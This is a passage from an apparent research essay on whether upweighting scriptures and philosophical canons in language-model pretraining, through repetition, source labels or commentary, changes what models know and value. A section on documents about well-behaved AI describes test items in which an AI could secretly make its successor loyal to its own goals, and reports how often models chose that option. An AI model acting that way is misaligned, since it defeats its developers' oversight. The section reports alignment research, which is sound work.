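Decisions about whole topics affect far more text than this. Cutting web pages on religion from 4.4% to 1.8% of the same run would remove 156 billion tokens, more than 15 times what the canon supplies at 20 passes. A developer who upweighted scripture and let Olmix set the other weights could easily train a model on less religious text than before. The training data would contain more Augustine and fewer parish websites, which may be what the developer wants, but it would also lose much of the ordinary writing in which believers describe their lives.

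Some arguments for upweighting depend on the volume of text, such as the hope of making wise characters common in pretraining. At these shares, those arguments hold only if the body of text is much larger or is used in a later, shorter stage of training.

### How many passes a scarce source can bear

For several years the usual limit was about four passes, based on work by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), who repeated an entire training corpus. According to Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, that work found that four passes were nearly as valuable as new text, with meaningful gains up to about 16 passes and none beyond 40. A canon is a different case because most of the rest of the training run would be new text.

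Sedova and colleagues studied this case in over 2,000 training runs, using models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments, they mixed between 50 million and 1 billion tokens of German into English web text, then measured how well the models predicted German text left out of training. The best number of passes over the German text grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. The steady supply of new English text delayed overfitting compared with training on German alone. French, Swahili and mathematical web pages gave consistent results.

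They describe the falling value of repetition with a formula. If the source has *D* tokens and the model makes *r* passes over it, the passes are worth as much as

*D* × [1 + *r*₁(1 − e^(−(*r*−1)/*r*₁))]

tokens of new text from the same source, where *r*₁ is a constant that they fit to the results. If *r*₁ were 10, four passes would be worth 3.6, twenty would be worth 9.5, and 120 would be worth 11. The last hundred passes would add less than the second and third did. In practice they would probably do damage, because in the experiments the loss on unseen German eventually started to rise.

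These limits depend on what the developer wants. Sedova and colleagues measured how well models predict unseen text, and the equivalent for a canon would be predicting a held-out commentary or dialogue from the same tradition. That measure matters if the developer wants a model to reason in the tradition's terms. A developer who only wants the model to quote the *Analects* correctly could train on it for more passes than is best by that measure, since recall of the text can keep improving after prediction of related text has begun to get worse.

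The best number also varies by subject. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu et al., 2026) tested one to seven passes over code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text. Mathematics did best at about five passes and the others at fewer. The best number of passes was higher for text that was easier to predict, with a correlation of −0.94 between the lowest loss and the best number. Philosophy is presumably harder to predict than mathematics, so its best number would be at the low end, but four subjects are too few for a reliable forecast.

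The most likely reason for the gap between five and twenty passes is the size of the source. In Li and colleagues' runs, one pass over the special source took up at least 2.5% of all training, so five passes took up an eighth of the run or more and displaced a lot of web text. In one of Sedova and colleagues' settings, one pass over the German text took up about 0.1%. One pass over the canon would take up 0.008%, which is closer to the German case but smaller than anything either group tested. Four to seven passes therefore look safe, twenty is plausible but needs testing, and nothing in these experiments supports 120.

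Repeating a small, excellent selection also did worse than using a larger one of slightly lower quality. Sedova and colleagues ranked web pages with a quality classifier and compared the top 1%, about 26 million tokens, with broader selections from the same ranking. After 30 billion tokens of training, the model trained on the top 1% had a loss of 2.80, and the model trained on a selection from the top 10% had a loss of 2.33. These losses correspond to average probabilities of about 6% and 10% for the correct token. In short runs, a selection from the top 5% did better than the one from the top 10%, which overtook it at around 5 billion tokens.

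By analogy, training on 500 works for four passes should usually teach a model more about a tradition than training on 50 works for 40 passes. The analogy is loose, because quality in this experiment meant similarity to the classifier's reference examples, and nobody has ranked scriptures that way. It also fails when the aim is for the model to know particular books. But it gives developers a reason to widen a canon before repeating it, for instance by adding the commentaries discussed in the next section.

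### Why small test runs mislead

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Repetition Mismatch* why testing a weight in a short run first can be badly misleading. Suppose the test run is 6 billion tokens long, a thousandth of the real one, and the canon gets 1%. The test uses 60 million tokens of the canon, so the model never trains on the same page twice. In the real run it trains on every page 120 times. Because the test doesn't include this repetition, it would make a high share look harmless.

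The remedy is to shrink the source along with the run. With a run 1/*S* as long and a source 1/*S* as large, the number of passes stays the same:

(*Rp*/*S*) / (*N*/*S*) = *Rp*/*N*

Zhou and colleagues used short test runs to estimate the best mix of web text and a set of 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, a run about a sixteenth of the full length misestimated the best share of web text by 85 percentage points. When they shrank the Wikipedia set in proportion to the run, the error fell to 10 points. But for the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, a single run with the shrunken set did worse than one with the full set. Mixtures of three sources needed more than one test run.

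Olmix's small models have the problem that Zhou and colleagues describe. They train on 3 billion tokens and hardly repeat any data, so their results can't be used to estimate the harm from repetition. Olmix has to rely on the limit of four passes to account for that harm.

A canon is harder to shrink for a test than Wikipedia is, because a small sample can leave out whole traditions. A sixteenth of a 500-million-token canon is 31 million tokens, which could still include something from every tradition. A thousandth is 500,000 tokens, or half the length of the Bible, which is too little to represent both the Talmud and the Pali scriptures. Tests of a canon will therefore have to be fairly long.

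The best number of passes may also depend on the size of the model, but two recent studies seem to disagree on how. Li and colleagues found that larger models did best with slightly more passes. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) reports that larger models did best with fewer. On a collection of mathematical text, 16 passes beat eight for a 50-million-parameter model, but for a 520-million-parameter model, eight passes beat 16 in all twelve paired comparisons, with half as much training.

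The designs explain the difference. Li and colleagues increased the length of training and the size of the special source along with the size of the model. Wang and Kanamori kept the source at 100 million tokens and 80% of the mixture, so a larger model had more capacity to memorise the same text and no extra training on other text to offset this. A canon such as the Pali scriptures matches neither design, because its size is fixed but the training run around it grows with the model. Sedova and colleagues found that longer training raises the best number of passes and that larger models lower it. In a real run the two effects would therefore oppose each other, and the available experiments don't show which is stronger.

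Wang and Kanamori advise carrying a few candidates forward from the small runs instead of a single winner. In their tests on medical abstracts and legal cases, three candidates chosen with small models included the best of the seven repetition counts they tried at 520 million parameters. Reusing the count that worked best at 80 million would have raised the loss by 0.85 on the medical text and 2.5 on the legal text, which are very large differences.

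### Early or late

The same number of passes over a source can be spread through pretraining or saved for later. In one set of experiments, researchers took 300 million tokens each of chemistry, written music and mathematical proofs, and trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens. Some models had the special text mixed in from the start at up to 5% of the training tokens, which meant about 33 passes at the maximum. The others trained only on general text. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the special text for as long as that helped.

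The models that had trained on the special text from the start predicted new text of the same kind better, with a loss 2.0% lower for music, 1.5% lower for proofs and 0.8% lower for chemistry. They also forgot less of their general knowledge during fine-tuning, because they had less left to learn. In pretraining, the special text was a small part of each step, mixed with general text, whereas fine-tuning on the special text alone led to overfitting after about five passes.

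A canon may not belong at the start, for two reasons. First, the benefit was greater for text unlike the ordinary web. English translations of famous scriptures are already common on the web, so they would probably gain less than chemistry did, while a collection in Pali or classical Arabic might gain more. Second, the researchers found that smaller collections did better when they were added later in pretraining, which fits the view of Olmo 3's developers that small sources belong in midtraining.

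The evidence on conduct leans more towards an early start. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam and colleagues varied when in pretraining they introduced safety measures such as rewritten versions of harmful text. Starting earlier generally made the models' safe behaviour more robust, most clearly after later fine-tuning on harmless material. The *Bhagavad Gita* bears much less directly on an assistant's behaviour than their data did on the behaviour they tested, so introducing it early may not have the same effect.

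A reasonable compromise is to include the canon in both stages. Ten passes over it during pretraining would take up 0.08% of the run, and four more in midtraining would take up 2% of that stage. The model would train on the works throughout, for a total of 14 passes, and most intensively near the end. Nobody has tested such a schedule on canonical texts.

### Memorisation as a cost

Repetition makes a model more likely to memorise a text word for word, and Sedova and colleagues note that larger models memorise more easily. With scripture this is partly a benefit, since a believer who asks for a verse wants the exact words. But if the edition is a modern translation under licence, the model may reproduce longer passages than the licence allows. If the translation is old, its wording may become the model's default, so that Legge's "God" keeps appearing in answers about the *Tao Te Ching*. Memorisation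 also makes the model harder to test, because a memorised commentary can be mistaken for the model's own interpretation.

Memorisation depends on the total number of times the model trains on a passage, including all the copies already on the web. In the audit's illustration, the line about cooking a small fish came up about 239 times without any upweighting, so twenty extra passes over the book would raise that by only 8%. For a commentary that exists on a single web page, twenty extra passes would raise the total from about 0.55, Olmo 3's average number of passes, to more than 20.

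This suggests setting the number of passes work by work. A developer could choose a target number of exposures, say 20, and add only what each work lacks:

added passes = max(0, target − existing exposures)

The fish line's book would get no added repetitions and the commentary would get 19 or 20. Famous works would take up no extra space and the model would be no more likely to recite them, while nearly all the added training would go to texts the model would otherwise hardly know. The method relies on the counts from the audit, and it counts a quotation on a web page the same as a passage read in context in the book. For a work that people often quote but seldom read whole, the developer should count exposures chapter by chapter, because the well-known lines may have hundreds of copies and the rest of the book almost none.

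## Source labels and commentary as alternatives to repetition

The evidence does not support repeating a small canon more than about twenty times, but a developer can increase the canon's influence in two other ways. One is to put a source label before each text. The other is to add new text about the canon, such as commentary, paraphrase or short moral reflections.

### How a label changes learning

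A label identifies the kind of document before the text begins, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the opening words. Training then adjusts P(next token | label, preceding tokens) instead of P(next token | preceding tokens). Usually only the document's own tokens count towards the loss.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used web domains as labels, so every Wikipedia article began with a line naming Wikipedia's domain. They left the labels out for the last 10% of training, because a model trained only with labels did badly without them. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on ten tests after 160 billion tokens, which matched a model trained without labels on 240 billion. They ran each experiment only once and did not test whether the benefit survives post-training.

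Replacing each domain with a random string gave the same 56.7%, so the benefit comes from grouping documents. A label such as "sacred" or "authoritative" would probably work no better than a random string.

A label has to be specific to help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training but labels for topic or quality did not. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) attributed the failure to overly coarse labels. A three-level quality score made no difference, but with a score ten times finer, a model matched after 60 billion tokens the performance an unlabelled model reached after 100 billion. For a canon, "religion" is probably too broad a label, and "Mishnah, tractate Shabbat, Kulp's translation" is more promising. A label naming James Legge and the year 1891 might also help a model attribute the word "God" in his translation of the *Tao Te Ching*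 to Legge rather than Laozi, though this use is untested.

The largest effect comes from an artificial experiment in *Physics of Language Models*, in which Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models on invented biographies. An eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies, whose details came up 100 times during training, and the rest were junk about people who hardly ever reappeared. The junk cut the amount of useful information that the models stored by a factor of 20. Putting a special token before every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two. The models learned from the data alone that the facts following the token were worth storing.

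In that experiment, text counted as "useful" if its facts recurred, whether or not they were true. The useful text also made up an eighth of the training data, whereas a canon of 500 million tokens would make up well under a hundredth, so the improvement for a canon could be much smaller.

Labels can also make models worse at inferring hidden context from short prompts, as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments with artificial languages. Someone who quotes half a verse without naming its source gives a model this kind of prompt. Gao and colleagues' unlabelled final phase reduces this risk, and a developer could copy it by labelling the canon in pretraining and removing the labels in midtraining. Labelling is already in use in large models, such as the one described in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), whose training texts began with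 their type, language, domain and source.

### Learning which sources to trust

A label may also affect how readily a model treats the text that follows as true. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this in two stages, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

1. They fine-tuned the model on statements that a made-up name stood for a famous person, for example that "xyz" was Cleopatra. Each statement carried one of two random tags. Separate questions and answers about "xyz" agreed with the statements under one tag and contradicted those under the other.
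2. They fine-tuned it on new statements with the same two tags, this time without any questions and answers that could confirm or refute them.

The model's answers to questions about the new names then agreed more often with the statements whose tag had proved reliable. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains this as the model working out a source's reliability from other training data. The effect was small but grew with model size. On one test, however, new statements with a tag the model had never encountered influenced it more than those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy data and name real training data as the next step.

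Learned trust is a problem when the trusted source is wrong. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false statements under the reliable tag more than true ones under the unreliable tag. A model could absorb copying errors from an edition with a good record in the same way.

### Factual reliability and religious authority

A label gains this kind of trust when the statements under it help a model predict other text. A date of birth can help in this way, but nothing elsewhere in the corpus can show whether the command to honour one's parents is correct. Other documents show only that people quote it, argue about it and often disobey it.

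The grading of hadith shows that a source's authority can rest on more than factual reliability. A sound chain of transmitters is evidence that Muhammad said something. Believers follow the saying because they hold that he was God's messenger, which no record of accurate transmission could establish.

Models seem to make a similar distinction. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a story about two villagers who forecast the level of a river. One had been right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. One of the two then attributed a local event, such as a summer fever, to either a natural cause (goat pens) or a spiritual one (the spirits of a burial ground). Five of the models raised their belief in a natural cause by 18 to 30 points more, out of 100, when the better forecaster supported it than when the worse one did. For spiritual causes, the difference was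 at most six points. The models gave spirits almost no credence to begin with, which may explain part of the gap. But when the story took place in a village where spirits exist, the gap remained in four of the five.

The forecasting record was in the prompt, so trust that a model acquires in training might spread differently. Still, the models' caution seems right, because forecasting rivers well is not evidence of knowing about spirits. If trust spread freely from one subject to another, distrust presumably would too, and Aristotle's *Ethics* would lose credibility because his *Physics* is wrong.

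Stating how reliable a source is does not work well either. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a predictor's answers even when told in the prompt that the predictor was right 0% of the time. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 open-weight models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible information reversed the preference. These experiments also tested prompts, but if pretraining works similarly, a well-labelled collection of sound hadith could influence a model less than the forged saying about seeking knowledge in China, which has far more copies. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a media-literacy test that proved difficult for models, suggests training with labels as one possible remedy.

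A more realistic aim for labels on canonical texts is to teach a model which source or tradition a claim comes from. A model that learns that a ruling is Shafi'i can report it accurately without treating it as binding on everyone.

### Commentary and paraphrase

Repeating a single wording can leave a model able to recite a text but unable to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li describe an extreme case in which models were trained on only one wording of each biography. The models memorised the biographies but could answer almost no questions about them, even after training on questions about other people. Varying the wording largely solved the problem. Famous scriptures already have this variety through translations and quotations, so paraphrase would help most with a work that survives in a single edition.

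Commentary varies the wording too, but it also adds arguments for particular interpretations. *Darshana Graph* (2026) aligns several commentators on the same verses of Indian philosophy, including Shankara, Ramanuja and Madhva, who disagreed about how the individual self relates to ultimate reality. Shankara reads a famous sentence in the Upanishads as "you are that", meaning that the self and ultimate reality are one. Madhva divides the same syllables differently and gets "you are not that". A developer who added only Shankara's commentaries would teach the model his school's interpretation along with the text.

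The most direct test of commentary is JKTech's self-published white paper, *Commentary As A Substitute For Pretraining*. It uses the collected works of Sri Aurobindo, a twentieth-century Indian philosopher, which total 6.1 million tokens of English prose. JKTech trained small models from scratch on these works and recorded commentary about them, in five proportions, and measured perplexity on passages of Aurobindo left out of training. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

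The best mixture drew 20% of its training text from the commentary. It lowered perplexity by 3.4% compared with training on Aurobindo alone, and the result held across three repetitions. Higher and lower proportions of commentary did worse. A model trained only on discussions of Aurobindo had a perplexity of 1,425.6, which means it could hardly predict his prose.

The benefit disappeared in a model that was already pretrained. Fine-tuning GPT-2-small, an old OpenAI model, on the same mixture made it 0.69% worse at predicting Aurobindo than fine-tuning on his works alone. Replacing the commentary with text by another author in a different style changed this penalty by less than a tenth. JKTech concludes that commentary supplies volume rather than content, so it helps only when text is scarce. This conclusion goes a little too far, because the replacement explains the penalty in GPT-2-small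 but does not show that unrelated prose would have produced the 3.4% gain. Predicting Aurobindo's sentences is also a poor test of whether a model understands him, and the study's 466 fill-in-the-blank questions did not distinguish between any of the models.

In a large pretraining run, commentary would mostly displace web pages instead of the canon, so the penalty might not arise. In the same study, marking each passage as primary or secondary text had no measurable effect. That fits Fan and colleagues' finding that coarse labels don't help.

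### Reflections attached to ordinary documents

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding commentary to the whole corpus and rewriting it as the experience of the same first-person narrator throughout. *Moby Dick*, for example, would begin with this narrator saying that he is reading *Moby Dick* today. Other documents would include moral reflections, such as a reader's thoughts on the biography of a scientist who falsified data. Aydin and colleagues expect values learned this way to be harder to remove, but they report no experiment.

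Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the idea in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They had a language model write first-person reflections for about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token run. Half of these documents, measured by tokens, were harmful and half were harmless. The reflections averaged 53 tokens each, cited articles from a constitution listing values for the assistant, and added only 0.55% to the training text.

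A 3-billion-parameter model trained with reflections from the start chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 18 percentage points less often than one trained without them. Adding the same reflections only at the end of pretraining did not produce this improvement. A smaller model with a shorter training run gained only about two points, even with reflections from the start. The gain also depended on post-training examples written in the same voice as the reflections. Minder and colleagues measured the probabilities that models gave to fixed options, so they don't know how the models would act when working freely.

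With this method, commentary on a short canonical text can fill far more of the training data than repeating the text would. Twenty passes over the *Tao Te Ching* would supply about one token in 20 million of Olmo 3's pretraining run, while reflections that cite the book could supply one token in 180. For example, a reflection after a news story about new parking rules might cite the book's warning about prohibitions. No published experiment has used a canonical text in place of the constitution, and a 53-token reflection has little room for the kind of argument found in the Talmud.

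Traditional commentary is mostly in the third person, so it may add knowledge of a canon without changing the assistant's conduct. In Minder and colleagues' smaller experiments, summaries and third-person reflections did almost nothing to make models follow the constitution. First-person reflections commit the assistant to a view, so reflections from both Shankara's school and Madhva's would commit it to contradictory views. In the online discussion of *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, one reader proposed modelling the persona on a committee of respected people from different meditative traditions. Such a committee might agree on compassion but would be unlikely to agree on the nature of the self.

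### When a model writes the commentary

Aydin and colleagues expect existing language models to do the rewriting, and they acknowledge that the new model would learn the rewriting model's values along with its knowledge, which they count as an advantage. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to represent a tradition, because the commentary added to the training data could include readings of the tradition's texts that no one in the tradition holds.

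Guan's results suggest the outlook that would enter. Survey participants, largely American Christians, reported religious beliefs they held, and the six models rated their confidence in those beliefs. Answering as themselves, the models averaged between 2.1 and 3.4 on a seven-point scale, while the participants averaged 5.4. A model with so little confidence in the resurrection would probably write about it as an outsider unless instructed otherwise.

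Instructions may not be enough, because a writer's beliefs can show in its reactions. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports shifts of 14 to 23 points across six models on kinds of test item left out of training. *Formal Raising* (2026) objects that model raising provides no way to inspect the values it conveys.

The volume of reflections makes this worse. At Minder and colleagues' rate, a 6-trillion-token run would contain over 30 billion tokens of them, three times as much as twenty passes over a 500-million-token canon. It is safer to use human commentary where it exists and to have a model paraphrase named commentators where it doesn't. Scholars from the tradition should check random samples of the paraphrases, which should be labeled as model-written.

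### Cost, effect and risk

The table compares the methods for a canon of 500 million tokens in a 6-trillion-token run.

| Method | Cost | Effect found so far | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 10 billion training tokens for 20 passes | Better prediction of related text, with shrinking gains | Recitation without understanding; one translation's wording as the default |
| Source labels | A few tokens per text | Same general test scores with a third less data; no results for canonical texts | Weaker answers to unlabelled prompts; errors from trusted sources |
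| Human commentary | Scanning, licensing and translation | 3.4% lower perplexity in one small study, and a slight loss in a pretrained model | One school's reading presented as the text's meaning |
| Model-written reflections | Writing about 600 million reflections | Safer choices in moral dilemmas, in a 3-billion-parameter model | The writer's outlook in place of the tradition's |

For a neglected legal manual, a developer should probably start with a precise label and commentaries from rival jurists, then repeat the whole set a few times. Reflections make sense only if the developer wants the canon to shape the assistant's conduct and is prepared to say which tradition's first-person voice the assistant will use.

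## Testing whether the weighting changed the model's values

A developer who upweights a canon can quickly check whether the model knows the texts better, but finding out whether its values changed is much harder. The two most relevant experiments used tiny models, and neither measured values directly. Larger experiments used modern documents about well-behaved AI systems or compassion for animals, so their results apply to a canon only by analogy.

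### Further training on scripture

In *Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained separate copies of GPT-2-Medium, a 2019 model with about 350 million parameters, on the Bible, the Quran, the Pali canon of early Buddhism, the Vedas and the Tanakh (the Hebrew Bible). They then tested how well each copy detected hate speech against religious groups. Every prompt included four solved examples. GPT-2 wrote a reply, and another model classified it as "hate speech", "no hate speech" or "unclear".

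The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are hateful) with recall (the share of hateful texts that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Further training on | All groups | Hate against Muslims | Hate against Jews | Hate against Hindus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.3 | 53.3 | 54.5 | 36.3 |
| Bible | 62.4 | 61.8 | 64.4 | 41.0 |
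| Quran | 56.9 | 56.3 | 58.3 | 37.5 |
| Pali canon | 54.4 | 54.2 | 55.1 | 37.7 |
| Vedas | 67.1 | 66.6 | 69.5 | 43.1 |
| Tanakh | 59.9 | 60.0 | 60.2 | 36.9 |

All five scriptures raised the score, and Liu and colleagues conclude that religious texts can help models with tasks of human concern. But the results for individual groups don't fit the idea that the models absorbed respect from the texts. Training on the Vedas improved the detection of hatred against Muslims by 13 points, while training on the Quran improved it by three. Training on the Vedas also improved the detection of hatred against Jews more than twice as much as training on the Tanakh did.

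A more mundane explanation is that further training made GPT-2 give more replies that the sorting model labelled "hate speech". If half the texts were hateful, a model that flagged every text would have an F1 of 66.7, about the same as the paper's best result. Separate figures for precision and recall would show whether this happened, but the paper gives only F1. It also has no comparison copy of GPT-2 further trained on a few megabytes of ordinary prose, which might have had the same effect.

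Two questionnaires on religious values would have been a more direct measure. The researchers gave them to a range of existing chatbots but report no results for the five retrained copies. They also suggest that more religious chatbots detect hate speech better. But two of the six chatbots they compared were in the same non-religious category and scored 9 and 56, so the category predicts little.

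### Two models trained only on philosophy

For their student thesis, *Corpus-Conditioned Bias*, Arora, Singla and Hui (2026) trained two 124-million-parameter models from scratch. One learned only from Western philosophy and religion, including Plato, Augustine, Kant and the King James Bible. The other learned only from Eastern works such as the *Analects*, the Upanishads and the Pali scriptures, all in English. They limited training to three passes because earlier runs had made more than 120 passes over the smallest collections, and the models reproduced their training text almost word for word.

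Both models then answered 284 prompts on subjects such as justice, death and free will, and the thesis measured each model's perplexity on the other's answers (higher means harder to predict). The average was 13,722 for the Western model on Eastern answers and 2,288 for the Eastern model on Western answers. The thesis also counted words typical of each tradition. Western words made up 77.7% of such words in the Western model's answers, and Eastern words made up 52.7% in the Eastern model's.

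These figures measure vocabulary. A model trained on cookery books and another trained on tax law would also have high perplexity on each other's texts, even if the models had the same values. The thesis needed to compare two models trained on different halves of the Western collection, to show how high perplexity goes within one tradition. The Western model also trained for longer, on about 69 million tokens by the thesis's settings, compared with about 43 million for the Eastern one.

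Another problem is that the Western word list includes ordinary English words such as "virtue", "reason" and "justice", while the Eastern list consists mostly of borrowed terms such as "dharma" and "nirvana". Legge's translation of Confucius uses "virtue" constantly, and each use counts as Western. Arora and colleagues attribute the Eastern model's weaker lean to translators' habits. A model can also use the word "karma" while rejecting the idea. And these models trained only on texts from their own tradition, whereas a canon would make up well under 1% of an ordinary pretraining run.

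### Comparing an American and a Chinese chatbot

Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025), in *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, studied values, but compared two finished commercial products. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 200 prompts about individualism and deference to authority. In one prompt, an engineer can lead a project that might greatly advance her career, but her struggling team needs her help to meet a deadline. GPT-4 advised her to offer the team a little time and protect her own project. ERNIE Bot told her to help the team.

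On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT-4 scored 1.21 for individualism and −1.05 for acceptance of hierarchy, while ERNIE Bot scored −0.89 and 0.76. The paper attributes the differences to the culture of the training text. But the models also came from different companies, with different post-training, rules about what to say and governments to satisfy. Any of these could produce the same scores, and neither company has published its training mixture. The paper is also careless in places, and its methods section doesn't make clear whether the Chinese model was ERNIE Bot or a rival from Alibaba.

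Dilemmas that forced a choice produced stronger leanings than unfinished sentences did. Ignoring the sign, GPT-4's average score was 1.35 on the dilemmas and 0.89 on the unfinished sentences, and ERNIE Bot's was 1.02 and 0.65. A test that only asks models to complete sentences may therefore miss differences in what they recommend.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

The best evidence that pretraining documents can change a model's choices comes from Tice and colleagues. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They tested the models on 4,174 questions in which an AI must choose between two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

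For 2,671 of the questions, other language models wrote thousands of articles, stories and reports about an AI in a similar situation. In one set the AI chose well and explained why, and in another it chose badly. Either set made up about 1% of the training tokens. The remaining 1,503 questions had no such documents. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before post-training.

| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
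|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

The model trained on documents about good AI made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Both models had the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. Documents added only in the last stages of training also had large effects.

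The drop on held-out questions is impressively large, but those questions came from textbooks on the same AI risks, and the same language model wrote them. The test consists of single questions with two possible answers, and the researchers trained each model only once. The added documents hardly changed the main personality traits measured by a questionnaire. They also did not stop models from becoming broadly malicious after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Average scores on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45%.

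After post-training, the model that had trained on documents about bad AI made fewer bad choices (21%) than the ordinary one, so a base model's score can be a poor guide to the finished assistant. The OLMo 2 assistant, of similar size, made bad choices 8% of the time on the same questions without any of the added documents. OLMo 2 differs in many ways, but its score shows that a model can reach a low rate of bad choices without special pretraining documents.

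Tice and colleagues also tested something closer to a canon by rewriting 5,219 public-domain stories to include a good AI. In one, Huckleberry Finn travels with a loyal AI companion. The stories came to 881 million tokens, compared with about 500 million tokens of targeted documents used at the same stage, but they reduced bad choices far less. The researchers suggest several reasons: the targeted documents resemble the test, novels spend most of their words on plot and scenery, and a small model may not apply a lesson from a story about rafting on the Mississippi to a decision about its successor. These reasons would apply even more strongly to a canonical work without an AI character, such as the *Mahabharata*.

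*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models in which training on stories of AIs behaving well reduced misbehaviour. So did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits. A developer who wrote canonical commentary to fit a particular test could similarly raise the score and mistake that for a change in the model's values.

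### Documents about compassion for animals

Compassion for animals is a useful test case because ordinary post-training rarely mentions it. Several canons teach it, though the experiments used invented research reports and policy memos instead of Buddhist or Jain texts.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant on about 2,500 such documents, and another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They scored both on 26 questions, such as how a city should move a colony of foxes out of a park. The model trained on documents scored 76.8% and the other 40.4%. The difference may be due to the amount of training text rather than its format, because the first model learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second from 0.19 million.

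A better-controlled comparison used 2,700 documents about animal welfare and a matching set about urban density, produced in the same way. After further training on 5,000 ordinary questions and answers, the animal-welfare model scored 55.7% and the urban-density model 44.8%. The animal-welfare model also scored higher on a test of compassion for people, whom its documents never mentioned. This suggests that the effect extended beyond animal welfare, although the test was short.

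The control matters because almost any training can raise such a score. The base version of Llama scored 10% on the animal questions, and ordinary question-and-answer training with hardly any animal content raised its score to 17–20%, probably because the model became better at answering questions in general. Without a control, a developer would have mistaken that rise for an increase in compassion. The test of scripture and hate speech has the same weakness.

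The documents' 36-point lead over question-and-answer training shrank to six points after 2,500 ordinary training examples and to half a point after 5,000. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that this conflicts with the lasting effect that Tice and colleagues found. They suspect the order of training explains the difference, because they added their documents to a model that was already an assistant. They also used about 5 million tokens, compared with more than 5 billion for Tice and colleagues.

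A follow-up, *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), tested whether the subject of later training matters. It started with a Llama model that had been trained on 3,000 compassion documents and scored 60.2% on 30 questions about animals. The score was 35.7% after training on 5,000 examples of general helpful answers and 65.2% after training on 5,000 coding examples. Reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for good answers, cut the score to 15.4% with helpfulness prompts and 30.3% with coding prompts.

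The title's claim goes further than the evidence. The helpfulness examples came from a dataset with known errors, and the model trained on them scored only 22% on control questions, compared with 56% for the original model, so it may have become worse in general. The study also did not give the same later training to a Llama model without the compassion documents, so it can't separate a loss of compassion from a loss of general ability. On the English questions in a second test, of moral reasoning, the gap between coding and helpfulness training was 25.5 points in one run and only 2.8 in another. Still, the danger for a canon is real. If a few thousand everyday examples can suppress a value, a developer has to test the finished assistant as well as the base model.

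### What survives post-training

Moral concepts seem to survive post-training better than moral preferences do. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* found internal directions for moral concerns already present in base models, and post-training altered them. A model can keep the concept of loyalty but change its answer on whether an employee should report a dishonest friend.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied preferences by training three base models on survey answers. Each answer matched the majority view of one of two groups, divided by political party, education or religion. The researchers varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They measured the result as

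agreement = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model sided with each group. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models leaned further towards the larger group than the training answers did. On other questions they leaned the same way, but less.

The researchers then tried to undo these preferences. A second round of training the models to imitate example answers reset even the most extreme preferences, as long as each group supplied roughly half of the new answers. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers had a much weaker effect, and a balanced set of pairs changed the models little. When the process included reinforcement learning, some models stayed unbalanced whatever the mixture of answers.

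All of these preferences came from post-training, so the experiment gives only a hint of what happens to preferences from pretraining. When Liu and colleagues began with a balanced round of imitation, most models ended up near an even split, whatever their leaning after pretraining. If a canon makes a base model more favourable to, say, religious views on divorce, a few thousand example answers about divorce could probably erase the effect.

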